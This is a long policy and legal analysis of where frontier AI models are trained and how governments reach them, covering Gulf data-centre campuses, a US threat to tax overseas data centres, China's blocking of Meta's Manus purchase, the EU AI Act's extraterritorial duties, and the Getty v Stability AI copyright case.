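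Developers save partly trained weights at regular intervals, so if OpenAI kept copies in another country, a strike on a training campus would erase only the progress made since the last copy. Replacing 100,000 destroyed chips would be much harder, and without a spare cluster, OpenAI might lose many months.

### How a developer picks a site

The usual argument for training AI in the Gulf starts with electricity. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, The National reports, though developers everywhere propose more projects than they build. In the Emirates, two state-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion solar plant with enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. A new gas plant at Al Dhafra will supply another gigawatt specifically to data centres.

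Those two plants would meet less than half the demand of the 5-gigawatt campus, which at full load would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. The Emirates also don't yet let companies buy clean power directly from a generator, which is a problem for those that have promised to use it.

Carnegie estimated that a developer would save two months by building in the Emirates rather than the United States, not counting any delay from the war. Brookings considers the United States one of the fastest places in the world to get power, partly because developers there are building their own plants next to their data centres. Saving two months is worth tens of millions of dollars on a 100-megawatt site, but a redesign to withstand drones could easily take that long.

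Money may be the stronger attraction. A Gulf fund can both invest in a developer and provide the computers. Luma AI, a Californian start-up that makes video models, raised $900 million in a round led by Humain and agreed to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. Its chief executive told Semafor that the American chip approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty. He plans to use Saudi Arabia mainly for inference, so Luma is an example of investment attracting customers more than of frontier training moving to the Gulf.

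A developer also has to protect its weights. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the possible thieves, and says they might also sabotage a model or gain hidden access. Keeping training at home and using the Gulf only for inference solves part of the problem, because training there would also expose the training data, the code and much of the developer's research. But every site that runs a model needs a copy of the finished weights, so a thief in Abu Dhabi could still take them.

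A company in Abu Dhabi faces legal risks from both governments because it has to follow Emirati law and depends on American permissions that BIS can change with little notice. The risk of such a change is fairly small at the moment for an approved American company, but a company that rents from G42 has to take April 2027 into account.

Training does not have to happen near users, so a developer that finds the Gulf too risky can consider anywhere else with enough electricity. Morgan Lewis mentions the Nordic countries, which have hydropower, a cool climate and stable politics.

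### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has tied itself closely to Abu Dhabi. It is a partner in Stargate UAE and told Reuters in September, six months after the strikes, that it was making "good progress". On 2 November 2026 it announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's models to plan oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). Needing that much money gives OpenAI a reason to keep its prospective investors' favourite project going, though the talks may have nothing to do with where it trains.

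Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, argued against large clusters in the Gulf. In a message to staff that Wired reported in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that giving authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain was dangerous because they could use it to gain military power or pressure democracies. He also thought that companies would compete to get closer to the Gulf governments unless a central authority stopped them.

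Amodei was writing to explain why Anthropic would nevertheless seek investment from the Gulf. He distinguished a purely financial stake from a data centre in an investor's country, and admitted that he wasn't happy about taking the money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company whose chip applications BIS now promises to review favourably, was one of the leading investors in another round in February 2026.

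Anthropic's position may be consistent, because its objection was to clusters, and an investor with a small stake can't cut off the power or walk into the server hall. But Amodei was worried about leverage, and an investor has some if the company will need its money again. OpenAI's position is different, since it has accepted both the money and the campus.

Anthropic is not on BIS's list of eight approved American companies. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because BIS does not explain in the preamble how it chose the companies, and a company with no plans in the Emirates has little reason to ask for approval.

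Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework have called for stronger security for model weights as models become more capable. Such a standard could allow a well-guarded building in Abu Dhabi and rule out a badly guarded one in Ohio. Amodei objected to the kind of government in charge, which a security standard does not measure. To turn that objection into a rule, a company would have to say which countries it excludes, and whether it would refuse only to train models there or also to keep finished weights there.

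### Arguments for and against building there

Supporters of the Gulf campuses say that in return for chips the Emirates badly want, the United States gets a wealthy partner, a promise to keep China out, and American companies in charge of the computers. The ambassador says "We are not hedging," meaning that the Emirates have chosen not to divide their business between American and Chinese suppliers, as they could have done.

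Brookings warns that once the campuses are built, host states could gain leverage over American decisions, because a company can't easily move a data centre and would find it costly to abandon one. In a diplomatic dispute, the Emirates could threaten to restrict a campus that OpenAI had come to depend on. The researchers compare this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, though they don't expect AI data centres to become that concentrated.

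For now the Emirates probably depend more on the United States than the other way round. Like Malaysia, they need a steady supply of new American chips, and they have also promised to invest heavily in America. This could change if much more American training moved to the Gulf. Limiting the share of its computing power that a developer can keep in the region would reduce that risk, much as the 7% limit in the Diffusion Rule was meant to.

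Another argument for building in the Gulf is that the United States may not be able to build enough data centres at home, where communities increasingly object to them and demand for power keeps growing. But even a serious shortage would only mean that American companies need sites abroad, not that those sites must be within range of Iranian drones. The Gulf's particular advantage is that its governments can provide land, power and money together, which suits developers who want to build quickly.

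Defenders of the campuses can reply that every location has risks, and that Khazna's data centres stayed open during a war. Their argument is fair for the first phase, which may well open close to schedule, but weaker for the next ten years. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed. The United States might then have to defend the campus or accept the loss of some of its most valuable computers.

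The Brookings paper is the first in a planned series and mostly sets out questions, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are. Google, one of the eight approved companies, funds the project through its charitable arm. Still, the paper usefully frames the choice as which kinds of work should go to which countries, and on what conditions.

That suggests developers should use the Gulf campuses mainly to run models whose theft or loss they could tolerate, and keep frontier training and their best weights somewhere safer. This is commercially difficult because customers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh want the newest models, and their governments are paying for much of the construction. A host government that receives only older models may start to question what it gained by giving up ties with China.

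## Keeping data centres at home: the United States and China

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then said they could, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). If he carried this out, Washington would be acting as a home state, telling its own companies where they may build, even in an allied country and even if no Chinese customer used the chips.

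China also tries to keep its AI industry at home, but it focuses more on people and technology than on data centres. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up whose founders had moved it from China to Singapore.

### An announcement without a policy

Trump gave no rate, starting date or legal authority for the tax, and he admitted that he hadn't told his officials about it. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attended the press conference. When an interviewer asked him two days later how the plan would work, he said he had not spoken to the president about it, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

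The remarks mixed up a ban, a tax and unspecified "penalties". A ban would stop a project, while a tax would let a company go ahead if the foreign site were worth the extra cost.

Trump's main reason was that "China will take all of them", according to Newsday's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). In September he had talked more about money, complaining that other countries would "make a fortune" from data centres and the United States would not, as Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026) reports. The economic reason is easier to follow than the one about China, because Chinese developers have mostly rented from Asian companies, and a data centre that Google or Microsoft runs abroad is among the easiest for Washington to control.

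Four days earlier, however, the government's own Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made it easier for American companies than for local ones to build data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. It had also repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its requirement to keep a minimum share of computing power in the United States.

### What the law would allow

Only Congress can create a federal tax. It can delegate some powers to the president, but IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that Trump named no law that would authorise this charge. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Many of them promised to restrain data centres, so they have little reason to pass a tax meant to bring more data centres to American towns, though some might want to tax Google anyway.

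US tax law already favours building at home. A company can immediately deduct the full cost of new computing equipment it uses in the United States, but it has to spread the deduction over several years if it uses the equipment mainly abroad. In 2025 Congress also ended an exemption for part of the profit that American companies earn on buildings and machines in other countries.

In Carnegie's model of a 100-megawatt site, each year of delay in the United States costs $543 million. A new tax on building abroad, set at 10% of the site's life-cycle value, or about $1 billion, would therefore cost as much as 22 months of delay. A developer that expected to wait three years for an American grid connection might well pay the tax and build abroad.

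Tariffs are poorly suited to keeping data centres at home because they tax imports, and a data centre in Finland is not an import. The US Supreme Court also held in 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs.

The same act might still support a ban. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can prohibit transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, and a data centre in Finland involves Finnish land, builders and electricity. In January 1968, when too many dollars were leaving the country, President Johnson used an older emergency law to limit how much American companies could invest abroad, including in Western Europe. The limits lasted until 1974.

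The president may therefore have more power to forbid foreign data centres than to tax them. He would have to declare a Google data centre in an allied country an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but judges have seldom questioned such declarations. If he banned foreign sites and then sold exemptions, a court might reasonably call that a tax.

American rules on outbound investment are poorly suited to keeping data centres at home because they cover only a few countries. Since January 2025, the Treasury has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing and has required companies to report others. Congress wrote a version of this programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to a few other adversaries. The programme can cover new facilities as well as share purchases, but it does not apply to Finland or Canada.

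Export controls could stop a project indirectly, by denying it chips. BIS could require licences for chip exports to Finland or tell a single company that it needs one. But it would have to justify this on security or foreign policy grounds, and it could not easily use the requirement as a tax. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications. The administration has already tested those limits. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* describes a deal that gave Nvidia and AMD licences for some sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.

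Trump may not need to use any of these powers, because a company that depends on the government for export licences, contracts and permits might drop a foreign project in response to a threat. Brad Smith of Microsoft had complained in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan 2026, *Brad Smith*). A vague threat is harder to challenge in court than a regulation, and it takes the government little effort.

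### Google in Finland, and other projects

The only example Trump gave on 20 November was a data centre in Finland. He did not name the company, but Kaleva's *Trump* (2026) reports that he had objected to Google's Finnish plans on 14 September. Google had just promised to invest €13 billion in the country in 2027 and 2028, with data centres at Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. Some of that money is for energy projects and local partnerships, so Google will spend less than €13 billion on computing. Google also agreed to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant, which will help keep the plant open.

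Less than a month after the announcement, a Finnish regulator had already ordered Google's project company to stop work at Muhos and Kajaani because it had cleared forest without an environmental impact assessment, Freedom Bunker reports. Journal de l'économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l’abattage illégal* (2026) puts the damage at 530 hectares and 400,000 trees, but describes work as halted at all four sites. Google admitted that it had fallen short of its own standards. Police are investigating possible offences at Muhos and expect to continue into 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande* (2026).

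The Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, says he worked hard to attract Google. With an election about six months away, his government is now considering heavy penalties and a bill that would put data centres last in line for electricity. Data centres have asked for 5 gigawatts of grid connections, more than the 4.4 gigawatts Finland's five nuclear reactors can supply. So far, Finnish environmental law has delayed the project more than anything Washington has done.

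Meta and Anthropic plan to build data centres in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. A Canadian site has few of the dangers of one in the Gulf, and Canada was in the Diffusion Rule's group of trusted allies. If Washington blocked those plans too, it would be hard to explain the policy as a way to keep chips from China.

A ban applied literally would reach much further. American companies operate 48%, by value, of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues counted. Equinix and Digital Realty, which build data centres and rent out the space, have sites in many countries, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). The ban would also cover American sites in the Gulf, which the same administration has promoted.

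If Washington banned American companies from building data centres abroad, they could still rent computing power from foreign owners. To close that gap, Washington would have to regulate the companies' use of computing power abroad as well as their construction. BIS faced the same problem with Chinese companies renting chips.

Microsoft gave the most detailed public reply. In an interview on 22 November, Smith said there was room to discuss keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States. But he said most data centres provide cloud services, which have to be near their customers. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", he said, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*.

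Smith has an interest in the answer, since Microsoft has promised to invest $17.5 billion in India alone between 2026 and 2029. He also exaggerates the technical problem, because many customers would hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second. The legal problem is harder to avoid. A&O Shearman reports that more than 100 countries have rules that keep some data within their borders. An American company that could not build data centres in those countries would lose customers to local or Chinese competitors without moving any of the work to the United States.

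Microsoft had prepared for a dispute of this kind. As part of its European commitments, it promised to go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations. That promise may reassure European customers, but Microsoft is an American company and would have to obey a US order if it lost in court.

### Local bans on data centres

The federal government wants data centres in the United States, but a growing number of American towns oppose them. Local and state moratoriums, which temporarily stop new projects, number more than 500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. Voters favoured limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

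These counts are a poor measure of how much capacity the country has lost. A moratorium doesn't reduce capacity in a township where no developer wanted to build, and some of the ballot measures were only advisory. But polls suggest that the opposition is widespread. Fakti.bg's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* reports that about three-quarters of voters in the Associated Press's election survey opposed a new data centre in their own community, and that about six in ten Americans in a separate AP-NORC poll supported limiting the number of new ones. People worry about electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy.

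Trump has answered that communities should ask for more money, and some already do. One Pennsylvania town has a list of 43 demands, and New York State has recommended that municipalities ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt. SpaceX is buying 418 homes near its main AI data centre. Trump also mentioned an unnamed place where residents would get $10,000 each.

Developers can probably afford this. At New York's suggested rate, a 100-megawatt site would owe $100 million, less than a fifth of what a year's delay costs in Carnegie's model. A company that could get quick approval at that price should pay it. But payments work only where the local government is willing to bargain, and a town that has voted against data centres may not be. They also don't help people further away who share the electricity grid.

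The federal government has limited power to overrule these decisions, because states and towns control most land use. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects, and to make data centres pay for the energy and grid upgrades they need. If the House agrees, the bill could shorten the wait for electricity and reduce one cause of the anger, but developers would still need to find a community willing to accept a data centre.

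Trump wrote in September that Google was going to Finland because it found American permits too difficult. A tax on foreign sites would not make permits easier to get. If American towns refuse data centres and Washington taxes foreign ones, companies may build less in total, or pay the tax and pass the cost on to customers. Some opponents of AI would welcome less construction, but Trump says he wants more.

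### China's limits on people, technology and data

China requires a licence to transfer certain technologies out of the country, whether by selling them, investing them in a foreign company or giving technical help. Since August 2020 the list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques. Personalised recommendation is among them, and its inclusion gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

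China also restricts individuals, usually without a published rule. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to other press reports, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

Beijing has been more relaxed about training abroad and seems to have tolerated the reported training runs in Southeast Asia, but its data rules restrict the practice. A company needs a security assessment before it sends abroad what the government calls "important data", or the personal information of more than a million people in a year. A developer could train on public web pages in Johor without much trouble, but would probably have to keep a Chinese bank's customer records at home.

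### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market and writing a report. Its owner, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. The company built Manus on models from other developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba, so the dispute was not about training a frontier model. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China.

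At the end of December 2025, Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said no Chinese owners would remain. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer and investment abroad. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Meta said the deal had complied with the law.

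Formally, Meta, an American company, had bought a Singaporean one. Beijing based its claim on where the founders came from and where they had developed the technology. It had leverage because the founders were in China when the authorities acted. Meta also risked losing revenue from advertisers in China, who brought it about $18 billion in 2024, roughly a ninth of its total, even though its social networks don't operate there.

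Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus is harder than blocking it would have been, because Meta had already begun to absorb the company and the engineers cannot unlearn what they learned from each other. The order's effect on other founders may matter more, because it showed them that moving a company to Singapore does not prevent the Chinese government from intervening.

### How the two claims compare

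| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the government wants to keep | Data centres, jobs and chips | Researchers, technology and start-ups |
| Whom it claims authority over | Companies with American headquarters | Chinese citizens and companies, including some that have left |
| Legal basis | None named so far | Investment review, technology export licences, exit bans |
| Action by late November 2026 | A threat | A prohibited acquisition and a reported travel ban |

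Trump's threat has a better basis in nationality than the rule on rented chips has in the chips' origin, because Google is plainly an American company. There is also a reasonable security argument for using that authority, since a government can most easily protect, inspect or stop a training run on its own soil. Bessent likened the president's concern to what happened with chip manufacturing, which the United States let move abroad and now depends on others for.

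That argument applies to only a small share of the data centres Trump threatened to tax. A limit on training the most advanced models abroad, which Smith was willing to discuss, would address most of Bessent's concerns and still let Microsoft serve a hospital in Helsinki. The Diffusion Rule included such a limit. But limiting only this kind of training would bring home few of the jobs and little of the investment that Trump also wants.

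China's claim on Manus depends on a looser idea of nationality, since the company had legally moved. A defender of the claim could say that the move was partly a way to escape Chinese law before a sale, and that Chinese universities and engineers had made the company possible. Since 2004, the United States has also continued to tax some companies as American after they move abroad, if their former shareholders still own at least 80% of them.

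The objection to China's methods is stronger when they target people rather than companies, because people can be imprisoned or separated from their families. A founder under an exit ban can't leave the country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own, with exceptions for national security and a few other grounds. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States also restricts what its citizens may do for foreign companies. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Some had to choose between leaving their jobs and risking legal penalties, but they could still travel.

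China's approach could also hurt its own industry. Founders who expect Beijing to claim whatever they develop in China have a reason to leave before developing anything, and foreign investors have a reason to invest elsewhere. Beijing may accept that harm if it thinks it would otherwise lose its best companies just as they become valuable.

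## European rules that apply wherever a model was trained

The European Union has little AI computing power and little say over who gets Nvidia's chips, but it has about 450 million potential customers. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in every member state, therefore sets requirements for companies that offer a model in the EU, almost regardless of where they trained it.

Copyright law is harder to apply to models trained abroad, because each country's law covers copying on its own territory. In 2025 the photo agency Getty Images had to drop a major claim in an English court because it couldn't show that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom.

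### Placing a model on the market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Placing it on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time. Free downloads and paid access over the internet both count.

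If a company trains a model in Texas and a software firm in Lyon pays to send it questions, the company has placed the model on the European market, even though the weights never leave Texas. If the company instead trained the model in Paris and offered it only in Brazil, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply.

The Act also has a rule for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It covers foreign providers and professional users of a system if its output "is used in the Union", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. A Brazilian agency that uses AI to screen job applicants for a Spanish employer could fall under it. But this rule doesn't trigger the special duties for large models.

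### Duties above 10^25 FLOP

Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is legally presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, including fine-tuning and any computation used to generate artificial training data.

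The threshold is a tenth of the one in the US Diffusion Rule. On the assumptions used earlier, the 20,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would reach it in about two weeks:

10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends, since developers plan their computing in advance. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

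Providers in this group must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The security duty comes closest to regulating a foreign data centre. If OpenAI kept the weights of a model it sold in Europe at Stargate UAE, it would have to satisfy the Commission that they were adequately protected in Abu Dhabi, where European inspectors have no right of entry.

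Foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the Commission's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Commission why. But the fines fall on the provider, so the Commission gets a contact in Europe but not necessarily any assets to seize.

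### What the Commission can do

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026. Negotiators left that timetable unchanged when they agreed in May to change other parts of the Act, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Companies have until August 2027 to make the models they released before August 2025 comply.

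The Commission can demand documents and test a model through its online interface or source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A developer with €20 billion in worldwide sales, €2 billion of it in Europe, could be fined up to €600 million, or 30% of its European sales. Even a company that earns most of its money elsewhere therefore has a reason to comply, as long as it wants to stay in Europe.

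In the year before its powers began, the Commission prepared companies for the rules. In July 2025 it published guidelines, a template for the training summary and a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing is lawful, but Meta must show compliance another way. Any fine will take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

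### Models outside the Act

A developer that never offers its model in Europe has none of these duties, even if a failure of the model could cause damage there. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, wherever the developer trained it.

A model that a company uses only internally is also largely outside the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer in California with no European customers could therefore use its best model for months to write code and help design the next one. During that time, a thief could steal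 the weights or the model could cause an accident. However, a developer that plans a European release still has to notify the Commission when its model reaches the threshold.

Companies can also withhold a model from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions, though they could still use products that others had built on them. Meta put a similar restriction in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

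Meta's main complaint was about data protection law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts for training, and the AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The company had also just released the text model Llama 3.1 in Europe, although it reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version. So the compute threshold probably did not drive the decision. Still, the episode shows that a large company may give up some European users, without moving its data centres, when it dislikes the rules.

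If a European firm builds a model into its own product after the developer withheld that model from the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider. This closes only part of the gap, because a small software company has little chance of documenting how Meta trained Llama. The company can't pass the duty to an importer either. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act's importer and distributor roles cover AI systems but not general-purpose models.

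### Recital 106 and training in Texas

To train a model on photographs or books, a developer has to copy them. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they have lawful access to for data mining, unless the owner has reserved the rights. A photographer in Berlin can reserve hers by adding a machine-readable notice to her website. If a developer copies her pictures in Germany despite the notice, it may infringe her copyright. If it copies them in Texas, American law applies, and the developer can argue that training is fair use.

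The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and these notices. Under *Recital 106*, the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by applying lower copyright standards. Freshfields describes the apparent aim as preventing a "race to the bottom", and MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) as preventing regulatory arbitrage.

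But the article that creates the duty doesn't mention copying abroad, and the EU's highest court has long held that a recital has no binding force of its own. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) treats the territorial reach of these provisions as one of the most prominent issues in the field. On a narrow reading, a policy to comply with EU copyright law only has to cover copying governed by that law, so the developer in Texas can ignore the notice. On a broad reading, the developer has to honour the notice everywhere if it wants to sell in Europe.

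The choice also matters for European companies. Under the narrow reading, the French developer Mistral has to respect the photographer's notice when it trains in Paris but could avoid it by renting chips in Texas, so European law would give Mistral an incentive to train abroad. The broad reading removes that incentive and fits the recital's purpose better, but it would require a court to derive a worldwide duty from an explanatory paragraph. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* also points out that the recital explicitly refers only to the copyright policy, not to the separate duty to publish a training summary.

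Even on the broad reading, the photographer would gain less than she might expect. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the Commission's AI Office monitors whether a provider has met its duties but does not check the training data work by work. The Commission could fine a company whose policy was missing or plainly a sham, but the photographer would not receive the money. To win damages, she would still have to show infringement under a copyright law that applied where the copying took place.

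### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability AI, an English company, in London, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that at least some of Getty's images were used in training, but said the copying took place on Amazon servers outside the United Kingdom.

The first version of Stable Diffusion shows how hard it can be to say which country a model comes from. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the model grew out of research in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability gave two of the researchers access to Amazon servers, and the training images came from a list of web links compiled by LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg.

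Some of Stability's staff worked in Britain, so Getty had reason to suspect that some copying took place there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty could not prove this because the training was complicated, Stability's records were thin, and Getty failed to follow up properly on new leads from the documents Stability disclosed. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all the work had used servers outside Britain. Getty abandoned the training claim shortly before closing arguments. It has a separate case in the United States, where Mondaq says most of the training took place.

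In a short High Court ruling in December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed Getty's claim about the training but insisted that the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on it. She did not decide where the training had happened or whether it would have been lawful in Britain.

Getty kept a second copyright claim, which did not require training in Britain. British law forbids a business from importing an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe the item is one. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The rule stops someone from printing pirated books abroad and shipping them in. Getty argued that it also covers model weights, because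 producing them in Britain would have meant copying Getty's photographs there.

The judge accepted in her November judgment that an intangible thing like a model can be an "article". But an infringing copy has to be a copy, and Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion does not store its photographs. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), she held that these sections concern dealings in a copy, not a process that may involve infringement but produces something that is not a copy. Gringras and Righini (2025), in *Sidley Discusses the UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, concluded that companies training abroad "face little legal threat" inside the United Kingdom unless an appeal changes the law.

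Getty won a limited part of its trade mark claim because some versions of the model generated images with Getty's watermark for British users. That claim depended on what happened when people used the model in Britain, so training it abroad was no defence.

The judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", calling the point novel and important. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty argues that the judge gave too little weight to the explicit wording of section 27(3). The section describes how someone made the article, which helps Getty, but the word "copy" is hard to reconcile with its argument. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal.

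A win for Getty would let British courts judge an imported model as if the developer had trained it in Britain. But the ruling might cover only models whose weights enter the country. People in Britain could download some versions of Stable Diffusion, but Stability ran its online service, DreamStudio, on foreign servers. A developer that keeps its weights abroad and sends only pictures or text to British customers could argue it has imported nothing. Under the AI Act, offering the same online service in the EU would count as placing the model on the market.

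Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* contrasts the Getty judgment with *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a music-rights society, in which a German court found that OpenAI's language model had retained copies of song lyrics. If a model contains copies, supplying it in Germany can infringe copyright there even if it was trained entirely in Texas. An adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Training abroad is therefore a much better defence for a developer whose model does not reproduce the works it learned from.

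### The British debate on foreign training

British politicians had already considered a rule like recital 106. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to make developers with links to the United Kingdom comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models, but the House of Commons removed the provision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required the government to publish a report, which had to consider models trained abroad, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*.

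A Lords committee called on 6 March 2026 for a market in licences and compulsory disclosure by developers, and rejected a broad copyright exception for commercial training, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). Asokan, in *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*, thinks the committee's most significant contribution may be its treatment of enforcement, particularly whether a licensing system can apply to models trained in countries with permissive copyright rules and used in Britain.

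Disclosure would have helped Getty find out what Stability copied and where. But if the records had confirmed that all the copying took place abroad, Getty would still have lost the claim.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed twelve days later. Ministers had originally favoured an exception that let developers train on published works unless the owners opted out. Wiggin reports that only 3% of respondents supported it and 81% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases. Creators and rights holders sent in most of the 11,520 responses, so these figures reflect the strength of their feeling more than public opinion. The government dropped its preference for the exception but did not replace it with another reform.

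The British government also declined to change the law on models trained abroad while the Getty appeal was pending, though some respondents wanted British law to cover those models. It wrote that any new enforcement measures should leave Britain able to get the latest technology, which suggests it worries about developers withholding their products. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer's threat to leave is more believable there.

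Doing nothing also has a drawback. In Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, the lawyer Andrew Moir says the government's approach will not prevent training on copyrighted works but will move the issue elsewhere, since developers can train anywhere. Under current law, a developer's products may compete with British creators' work at home while the creators' best legal claim is in an American court.

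### Does market access make location irrelevant?

The argument for regulating at the point of sale is that customers don't move when a developer does. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used this point to help explain the Brussels effect, her name for the spread of European standards through companies that want to sell in Europe. Under the AI Act, a developer that offers a model in France has the same duties whether it trained the model in Texas, Johor or Abu Dhabi.

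Suppose a developer makes €500 million a year in profit in Europe before paying to comply with European rules. If compliance costs €200 million a year, it should comply and train wherever chips and electricity are cheapest. If compliance costs €600 million a year, it should leave the European market, but it still has no reason to move its training. The rules affect where the developer sells but not where it trains, as long as they treat foreign and domestic training alike.

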